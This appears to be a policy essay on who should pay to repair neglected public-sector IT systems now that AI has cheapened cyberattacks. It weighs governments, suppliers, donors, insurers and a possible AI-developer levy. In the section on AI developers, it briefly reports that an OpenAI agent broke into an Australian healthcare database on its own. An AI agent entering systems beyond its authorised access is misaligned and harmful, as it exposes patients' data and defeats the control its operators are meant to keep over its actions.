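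In early 2026 the United States also began to leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates capacity building. According to Just Security, the forum has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 countries. *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the administration considered the forum and a European centre it was also leaving duplicative, inefficient and out of line with American priorities. The think tank accepts that a government may reassess its commitments but argues that no other body coordinates capacity building worldwide. Chris Painter, a former president of the forum's foundation, told CyberScoop that the forum was non-political and had done good work in the Western Balkans and elsewhere.

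### Did others fill the gap?

Ukraine is the best test of outside help because its donors publish running totals. The Tallinn Mechanism coordinates civilian cybersecurity aid to Ukraine from 14 countries. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Tallinn Mechanism* (2024), this aid includes hardware, software, incident response, training and satellite terminals. The Cipher Brief reports that the United States had guaranteed half of the money but cut off its funding in 2025.

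| Date | Total commitments |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over €200 million |
| October 2025 | €241.7 million |
| March 2026 | €302.6 million |

Donors committed about €200 million in the first year and about €100 million in the following 15 months, to March 2026. If the United States provided half of the first €200 million, the other donors gave about €100 million that year and, at the same pace, would have given €125 million over the next 15 months. On these rough figures, they kept giving at close to their earlier rate but did not replace the American share. However, the totals do not show each country's contribution, and the United States was still listed as a member in October 2025, so it may have given some of the later money.

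The increase over the winter may not be new money either. Global Affairs Canada's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025) announced a further €60.9 million for 2025, and the total in the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026) is exactly that much higher than October's.

The mechanism is still running. Britain and Italy were due to take over the costs of its project office in 2026 from ESTDEV, Estonia's development agency, according to the agency. Some contributions are small. Italy promised another €1 million in July, bringing its total to €2 million, according to Babel's *Italy to allocate another €1 million to strengthen Ukrainian cyber defense* (2026). Italy had already spent almost €900,000 on modernising digital infrastructure and building a secure network in the Ternopil region. This is one of the few projects described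 here that paid to renew systems.

There are no comparable totals for the Western Balkans. France and Slovenia helped Montenegro set up a regional training centre before the American cuts, so it is not a replacement for the IBM contract.

Several international bodies also help poorer countries, though mostly with advice and training. The World Bank launched a cybersecurity trust fund in August 2021 to pool donors' money (World Bank, 2021). The World Bank's *Cybersecurity Multi-Donor Trust Fund Description* limits the fund to building the capacity and resilience of low- and middle-income countries. According to fundsforNGOs (2026), the fund helps governments develop policies and strategies. The same article describes the Bank's $40 million programme in the Philippines, which covers telecoms and broadband networks. The ITU helps countries plan national incident response teams and runs exercises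 for them.

Under a 2025 law, the EU has a cybersecurity reserve of private companies, which it keeps on retainer to help after serious incidents. Member states can call on them, as can some neighbouring countries in the EU's digital funding programme. But the reserve has only about €12 million a year, less than a quarter of what the HSE spent in 2021 alone responding to its attack. In a month like October 2026, several countries might need it at once.

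### Help within the United States

Local governments in rich countries depend on outside help too. In 2021 Congress created a four-year, $1 billion programme of cybersecurity grants for state and local governments. States that take part must direct 80% of the money towards local services. That is about $200 million a year, or $2,200 for each of the country's 90,000 or so local governments. This is too little for a small town to hire a security analyst for a month, so the grants work best when a state buys services for many towns together.

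The programme's authority lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 but provided no new money, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (2025). Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to fund it until 2033, but the Senate has not acted on it. In June a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

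The federal government has also withdrawn part of its funding from MS-ISAC, a centre that gave free monitoring and other security services to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators, including hospitals and schools. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner to restore funding at $50 million a year. That is less than $2,800 for each organisation the centre served. Sharing the centre spreads its cost, which is also why small banks share a supplier.

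For a time, towns could not use their federal grants to buy the centre's services either. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FEMA, which administers the grants, allowed towns to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several, because it could not judge whether a bundle's price was reasonable. *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an undated notice from the centre's operator, the Center for Internet Security, says the grants can now pay for membership too.

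Small jurisdictions seem to have lost the most from cuts to outside help. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports officials' warnings that staff cuts at CISA had weakened working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) covers a survey report in which state technology chiefs raised similar concerns about small jurisdictions and unreliable funding. These accounts come from people who want the funding restored, but the towns they describe have few other sources of help.

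### Activities and results

Most published evidence consists of activity counts. MICITT reports that it and its partners taught more than 11,000 people about online safety. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says the Tallinn Mechanism has more than 25 projects under way or finished. The mechanism's own statements give totals in euros. None of these figures shows whether attackers did less damage.

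MICITT also cites a 2025 report by the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States, which placed Costa Rica among the five Latin American and Caribbean countries with the most mature cybersecurity. This ranking is closer to evidence of a result, but maturity scores, like the Global Cybersecurity Index, mainly describe institutions and policies.

Better evaluation would be possible in Costa Rica. If MICITT planned to connect 80 municipalities to its monitoring over two years, it could choose by lottery which 40 to connect first, then compare the two groups after a year. Counting incidents would be misleading, because the connected group would detect more of them. Days of lost service and the number of stolen records would be fairer measures. If the connected municipalities lost an average of one day of service and the others lost four, donors would have good evidence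 that monitoring helps.

In the United States, by contrast, FEMA no longer requires recipients of the federal grants to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a yearly self-assessment, although it may introduce a different assessment later. Self-assessments are weak evidence, but dropping the requirement makes it harder to tell whether towns improved after they received money.

### Criticisms of aid programmes

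Many projects end while the systems they protect are still in use. Southern Command's project in Costa Rica was to last three years, but people may need a benefits portal for twenty. Those who run the programmes largely agree that lasting support matters. According to a World Bank text carried by fundsforNGOs, cybersecurity works best when it is "strategic, coordinated, and sustained". MICITT has responded to this need with a permanent team of 21, which no longer depends on emergency measures. But Costa Rica still lacks a cybersecurity law, which Molina called a debt the country had yet to settle.

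Critics also complain that donors follow their own priorities. Even The Cipher Brief, which opposed the American cuts, says that USAID and State Department bureaus chose projects separately, often for regional reasons, without coordinating with allies or companies. It recommends putting one State Department bureau in charge. Under the Tallinn Mechanism, the Ukrainian government must confirm that it needs what donors propose to send. This prevents obvious mismatches, though a government at war may accept equipment it would not have chosen.

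Trained staff may also leave for better pay. If a donor trains 20 people and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, only about eight will still be there after three years. The training isn't wasted if the others go to a local hospital or bank, but the ministry has to train replacements. MICITT has asked South Korea and a regional development bank to fund a permanent system for training specialists, modelled on a Korean programme. This would not stop people leaving, but it would make them easier to replace. Both were still considering the request when MICITT published its annual report.

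Aid can also tie a country to the donor's companies. The Cipher Brief presents this as a benefit because American money helped countries buy American telecoms equipment instead of Chinese. A recipient may well prefer the American product, but it will have to keep paying for it after the aid ends. The Tallinn Mechanism opened to private companies in 2026 and says it wants them to offer value for money and work with Ukrainian firms, which could leave more maintenance skills in Ukraine.

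This dependence is likely to cause trouble first with software licences. If a donor pays $1 million a year for a country's security software and then stops, the finance ministry must find the whole sum at once or let the protection lapse, as PhilHealth did. The donor could instead pay the full price in the first year, three quarters in the second, half in the third and a quarter in the fourth. The ministry would then have a budget line for the software for three years before paying the full price.

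## Who should pay for the repairs?

Suppose engineers offer to repair the ministry's portal for $10 million, which covers a new version and ten years of maintenance. The repair would cut the chance of a serious breach over those ten years from 60% to 10%. The table includes foreign banks because criminals could use stolen identities to borrow from them.

| Who would lose | Loss in a breach | Expected loss that the repair prevents |
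|---|---|---|
| Government | $8 million | $4 million |
| Citizens | $18 million | $9 million |
| Foreign banks | $4 million | $2 million |
| Total | $30 million | $15 million |

The repair is worth doing because it costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of losses. But a government that counts only its own losses would pay $10 million to save $4 million, so it will refuse. Citizens won't organise the payment themselves either. If the portal holds files on 2 million people, the repair is worth an average of $4.50 to each, and no single person's $4.50 decides whether it happens. Murphy and Stone describe the same problem in companies, which are rarely liable for what a breach costs their customers and may rationally ignore that cost.

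Cheaper attacks make the gap matter more. Suppose that, before AI, the repair would have cut the chance of a breach from 25% to 5%. It would have prevented only $6 million of losses, so it would have been sensible not to repair the portal. AI has made the repair worthwhile for everyone combined, but still not for the government alone.

A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) imagines an island where each landowner builds a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the least careful owner determines everyone's protection. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies this idea to computer security. It finds that when safety depends on everyone's combined effort, whoever has the most to gain relative to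 their costs does the work and the others benefit for free. When safety depends on the weakest member, whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs determines how safe everyone is.

Ireland's connected hospital network resembled the sea-wall case because intruders who got into one part of it could reach other hospitals. In such a network, a well-run hospital may gain more by paying for a weak neighbour's repairs than by further improving its own defences.

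### Four principles

| Principle | Who would pay for the portal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever caused the risk | Criminals, then the supplier that wrote the flaws and the ministry that let maintenance lapse | Criminals rarely pay, and the other two blame each other |
| Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply | The supplier for the code, and the ministry for its budget and contracts | The supplier has no contract to maintain the code |
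| Whoever benefits | Citizens $6 million, the government $2.7 million and foreign banks $1.3 million | The banks benefit even if they refuse to pay |
| Whoever can afford it | Taxpayers in rich countries, large banks and AI developers | They may have had no part in the neglect |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the second principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under this principle, the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pays for it, even if someone else is more to blame, because having to pay gives that party a reason to avoid the accident.

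That is a good rule for systems not yet built. It is less useful for the portal, because billing the supplier in 2026 can't change how it wrote the code in 2014. For old systems, who benefits and who has the money matter more.

### The owning government

The government chose the portal, decided what to spend on it and can tax the citizens who would benefit from its repair. If it counted citizens' losses as well as its own, the $10 million repair would save $13 million, and the government would need no outside help. A finance ministry could require departments to count those losses whenever they request money for a repair or decide against one. Making owners pay also gives them a reason to maintain the next system. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment.

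The objection is that some governments can't raise the money without doing worse harm elsewhere. In a country where employing a nurse costs $5,000 a year, $10 million would pay 200 nurses for ten years. A repair can pass the test in the table and still be a worse use of money than a vaccination programme.

Britain can afford to repair its own systems, but its plans so far pay more for coordination and for finding flaws than for replacing old software. Horton's *UK government launches 210 million cyber action plan* (2026) reports that the government published a Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026 with more than £210 million of funding. The money supports a new unit that coordinates risk management and incident response across government. The sum is less than a tenth of what the government spent on legacy technology in 2019. Cyber Exchange's *Government sets out refreshed plans to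 strengthen public sector cyber security* reports that the government admits in the plan that it will miss its target of making every public organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities by 2030. RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) quotes MacColl, a researcher at the London think tank, who saw more urgency but doubted that the measures and funding would make a difference.

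The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) also holds government to requirements equivalent to those for essential services. If someone enforces these requirements, they could matter more than the £210 million, because a department couldn't then treat repair as optional.

The October Budget added £154 million for cyber defence. This includes £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, which is meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that success depends on execution as well as technology. The sums are also small. If each of the 64 or so British legacy systems that officials rated red cost £7.5 million to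 repair, about the same as the portal, the total would be £480 million, about three times the package.

A separate National Cyber Action Plan, covering the wider economy, is due on 9 December. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government first meant to publish it by the end of 2025 and has not officially disclosed its full contents. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced parts of the plan on 3 December, including £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses. The announcement includes no money for replacing old systems in hospitals or councils.

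It does promise to ban ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure providers. The ban would cost the Treasury little and could make some attacks unprofitable. The clinic in the earlier example was only just worth attacking, even after attacks became cheaper. If a ban cut the average gain from attacking it by more than a sixth, an attacker would expect to lose money. But a hospital that was attacked anyway could no longer buy a key to unlock its files, so it would need money for backups before the ban took effect. A ban also would not deter spies, or criminals who can sell the data to someone else.

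The American bills to renew local cybersecurity grants and restore MS-ISAC's funding also rely on taxpayers, and neither has become law.

### The supplier

A supplier knows its own code and can correct a flaw for all its customers at once, but it has little reason to do so if a contract caps its liability. Without the cap in the earlier example, the supplier would save eight times what it spent on extra security work.

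Liability would also change which company wins the contract. The careful bidder for the portal asked for $5 million and the careless one for $4 million. If each had to add the compensation it expected to pay, $400,000 for the careful design and $2 million for the careless one, the bids would rise to $5.4 million and $6 million, and the careful company would win. The ministry would pay $5.4 million instead of $4 million, but that price would cover the expected compensation.

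Software makers have long resisted liability for cyber breaches. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces the debate back several decades and says the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy revived it. According to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, US proposals stalled over disagreement about how much care the law should require of software makers. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argues that liability would stifle innovation. In the abstract that Schneier reproduced, Hathaway puts more of the blame on the industry, which she says prioritized rapid release over secure design for decades.

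For the portal, a better objection than lost innovation is that it would be unfair to charge the supplier for all the consequences when the ministry refused to pay for maintenance. It might also be useless, because a supplier with sales of $6 million a year can't pay a $10 million bill. If the supplier went bankrupt, the ministry and sixty councils would have nobody to run their systems.

#### What the European laws cover

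The European Union has gone furthest in holding software makers responsible, through two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products, and regulators enforce them with fines. The new Product Liability Directive lets people who suffer certain kinds of harm claim compensation.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide free security updates. It must normally support a product for at least five years, or longer if people can reasonably expect to use it for longer. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and the main obligations start on 11 December 2027. The Act also encourages manufacturers to consider releasing the source code when support ends, either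 to the public or to a company that will continue the work, but does not require them to release it. The portal's ministry could benefit from such a release.

Many public systems fall partly or wholly outside these rules:

- **Custom-built systems.** The Act covers a product that a supplier makes for one business customer, but the two can agree to different security terms. A ministry that wants a low price could give up its free updates. Software that a public body develops only for its own use is outside the Act.
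- **Hosted systems.** Software that runs on the supplier's computers and that people merely visit usually falls outside, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the European Commission's guidance. There is an exception for remote processing that a product needs in order to work. If the portal had a mobile app, for example, the server behind the app might count. Many cloud companies instead come under NIS2, the directive that also covers hospitals.
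- **Systems already in use.** Products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet only the reporting duty, unless somebody substantially modifies them.

Orrick notes that under the Cyber Resilience Act, whoever substantially modifies a product legally becomes its manufacturer. A small company offering to repair an old system might therefore worry about taking on duties for code it did not write. The European Commission's guidance reduces this risk, because substantially modifying an older product does not oblige anyone to bring all of it up to the new standard. An ordinary security patch probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. But the guidance isn't legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so courts could decide differently.

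The Product Liability Directive reaches hosted software more easily, because it treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union applies no-fault liability to software, so a victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Missing security updates can make software defective. A supplier can't use its contract with the ministry to avoid a victim's claim.

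The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than the original. Older products stay under the previous law unless someone substantially modifies them.

The directive covers harm to people, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so a ministry can't use it to recover the cost of a repair. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. A patient whose treatment went wrong because hospital software failed might therefore have a claim, while someone whose salary history appeared online probably would not.

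| Public system | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Custom-built by a supplier | Applies from December 2027, but the contract can weaken it | Applies to new systems |
| Built by the public body for its own use | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Hosted and reached through a browser | Usually does not apply | Applies to new systems |
| Already installed | Only the reporting duty, unless substantially modified | Does not apply, unless substantially modified |

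If the portal were in the EU, neither law would make its supplier pay any of the $10 million, because the portal opened in 2014, the supplier hosts it, and claimants use it through a browser. The laws should help more with the commercial products that public systems run on. A ministry that buys a new database in 2028 will have a legal right to several years of free patches.

Britain is further behind. In the October Budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is already consulting until 14 January on whether product liability should cover software and AI. Martin reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords, would place duties on operators of critical infrastructure and their suppliers but not on software developers in general. The government does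 not expect to enforce it until 2028.

### AI developers

Because of AI, the repair in the example would prevent $15 million in losses instead of $6 million. The companies that built the models earn money from them, while the ministry bears the extra $9 million of risk. Those companies are also well placed to reduce some of that risk by blocking attackers' requests and giving defenders early access.

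AI companies have voluntarily offered some help. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with a promise of up to $100 million in usage credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Earlier that year, OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for cyber defence. Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, which are now the cheap parts of a repair. Repairing the portal also requires people who know benefits law and a supplier willing to hand over the code, so cash would help more. A credit also costs the company less than its face value, because running a model costs less than customers pay for it.

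A levy would make the contributions compulsory. The closest precedent is the American Superfund law of 1980, which taxed oil and chemical companies to help clean up toxic sites, including those whose polluters had disappeared or could not pay. Congress first planned to raise $1.6 billion over five years. For illustration, a 0.1% levy on annual AI sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, enough for ten repairs like the portal's.

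Liability would make a developer pay for particular attacks. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers of the largest models if they broke safety duties and very serious harm followed, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil went further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing that developers pay for some harms even if they had taken reasonable care.

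AI developers can reply that attackers commit the crimes and that owners failed to secure their systems. Some evidence supports this. The AI-driven attacks that the NCSC saw used familiar weaknesses, and good maintenance seems to have limited the damage at Monterrey's water utility. AI developers also didn't create the flaws in these systems, whereas Superfund's chemical companies made chemicals of the kind found at the sites.

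Several parties can share responsibility for one breach. A developer that sells anyone who asks an AI tool that can break into systems is partly responsible for the resulting attacks, even if the systems were poorly secured. The argument that only the system's owner is responsible is weakest when a developer's own agent breaks in, as OpenAI's agent did at an Australian healthcare database. No outside criminal was involved, so OpenAI should pay to investigate the breach and repair any damage the agent caused.

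The harder problem is making foreign developers pay. An attacker can run a Chinese company's open-weight model on a private computer, leaving no record of which model was used, and American courts could collect little from that company. A levy on American developers would then fall on firms that monitor their users and miss those that do not. Charging less to companies with strong safeguards would partly correct this imbalance but would raise no money from abroad.

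Liability best suits cases where records connect a model to an attack and show that its developer ignored clear signs of misuse. A small levy is better for the general increase in risk, which nobody can trace to one company. Governments can't show how much of the damage each developer caused, so they should justify the levy by who benefits from AI and who can afford to pay.

### Donors and development banks

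Foreign help is easiest to justify when a government is too poor to pay and foreigners would also suffer from a breach. Donors could pay to secure the weakest systems, like the careful landowners on Hirshleifer's island paying to raise the lowest wall. Existing programmes give useful sums, such as the $25 million American grant to Costa Rica, but they rarely pay to replace old applications.

But if the government pays no more than the $4 million it saves, and donors pay no more than the $2 million that foreign banks save, the ministry is still $4 million short. The government or the donors would have to cover the rest out of concern for the citizens.

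A loan helps less than its size suggests, because the country has to repay it. Suppose a development bank lends the full $10 million for ten years at 2% interest, with repayment at the end, to a government that would otherwise borrow at 8%. The government saves $600,000 a year in interest, which is worth about $4 million today. The repair still costs it about $6 million, more than the $4 million it counts as the repair's benefit. A loan suits a government that wants the repair but lacks cash this year, though it will not persuade one that doesn't think the repair is worthwhile.

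Aid can also pay for repairs that a government could have funded itself. If a finance ministry had set aside $3 million for the portal and a donor then offered $3 million, the ministry might move its own money to a road. Donors can reduce this risk by asking to see the maintenance budgets for earlier years and paying only for spending above that level.

### Insurers

Insurance would turn an uncertain loss into a yearly bill, which a finance ministry is more likely to notice. If it covered the government's $8 million loss, a fair price would be $480,000 a year before the repair and $80,000 after it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer can also inspect a system before covering it and require basic measures such as two-factor authentication.

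But saving $400,000 a year adds up to $4 million over ten years, the same benefit the government found unpersuasive before. Insurance covers only the losses the policyholder would otherwise bear. If the law made the government compensate citizens in full, and the policy covered those claims, the saving would rise to $1.3 million a year and the repair would pay for itself in less than eight years.

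Insurers may also refuse to cover the systems that most need repair. One breach of a shared supplier could produce claims from hundreds of customers on the same day, and an insurer must hold enough capital to pay them all. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude the most serious state-backed cyberattacks from their specialist cyber policies. A government's policy might therefore not cover an attack by a hostile state.

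Through Britain's Flood Re scheme, which began in 2016, insurers share risks that they would otherwise avoid. The scheme makes flood insurance affordable for homes at risk of flooding, and at first it collected £180 million a year through a levy on home insurers. The insurers can pass this cost on to all their customers, so other households end up paying. A similar pool for small hospitals and councils would spread the cost of breaches, but it would prevent breaches only if it also required repairs.

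### Dividing the $10 million

No single payer is both responsible for the portal's condition and certain to have the money. The costs could be divided as follows.

| Payer | Share | What it would provide | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $6 million | Most of the new version and its maintenance | It saves $4 million itself and should count its citizens' losses |
| Donor or development bank | $2 million | A grant towards the new version | Foreign banks save $2 million |
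| Supplier | $1 million | Its code, and staff time to explain it and move the data | It can do this work more cheaply than anyone else |
| AI developers | $1 million | Cash from a levy for people to review and test the code | AI has made the repair more urgent |

These shares are a judgement, and a different country would need different ones. In a very poor country, the donor might pay $6 million and the government $2 million. The government should still pay something, because it has to maintain the new portal and will take more care over a system it helped buy.

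Insurers do not appear in the table because they would pay nothing at the start. They could offer a lower premium once a tester had confirmed the repair.

The shares assigned to AI developers and the supplier are the smallest and the least certain, because no levy on AI developers exists to pay for such repairs and the supplier may refuse to work without payment. The government should not wait for either. If it paid their $2 million as well as its own $6 million, it would spend $8 million, which is less than the $13 million that it and its citizens would save. Spending two years agreeing exactly how to split the bill could cost more than the disputed money, since the portal would be open to attack throughout.

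### Paying without rewarding neglect

A second ministry that spent $400,000 a year for ten years maintaining its own portal would have paid $4 million and would need no outside help. The ministry that neglected its portal would receive $4 million from the donor, the supplier and the AI developers. Other ministries would notice, and some would cut their maintenance budgets.

Flood Re tries to prevent something similar by excluding homes built since 2009, so that developers can't count on it when they build on flood plains. A repair fund could likewise cover only systems that public bodies bought before a fixed date, such as the day the government announced the fund. A public body that bought a badly supported system after that date would have to pay for the repair alone.

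The donor could also pay its $2 million in stages, with $800,000 when the new portal opened and $200,000 a year for the next six years, as long as an independent tester found that urgent patches were in place. The ministry would then lose money each year that it neglected the portal. The second ministry should be able to apply for the yearly payments too. This would cost the donor more, but careful maintenance would no longer be a disadvantage.

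Suppliers need a similar rule. If the fund paid the old supplier $10 million for a new portal, it would profit from neglecting the old one. The ministry should put the work out to tender and require the winner to hand over the code and agree to patch deadlines. It should let the old supplier bid for more public work only after that company shares what it knows about the old portal.

These conditions are hard to enforce after a breach, because a donor that cares about the victims will help them even if it once threatened not to, and the recipient knows it. James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma. Few donors would let families go without benefits because a ministry had skipped its maintenance payments, so it is safer to collect the maintenance money before the repair starts. The ministry could put two years' worth, or $800,000 at the second ministry's rate, into an account that pays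 the maintenance company directly, and be required to top it up every year. If a later minister stopped topping it up, the donor would have up to two years to object before the patches stopped.
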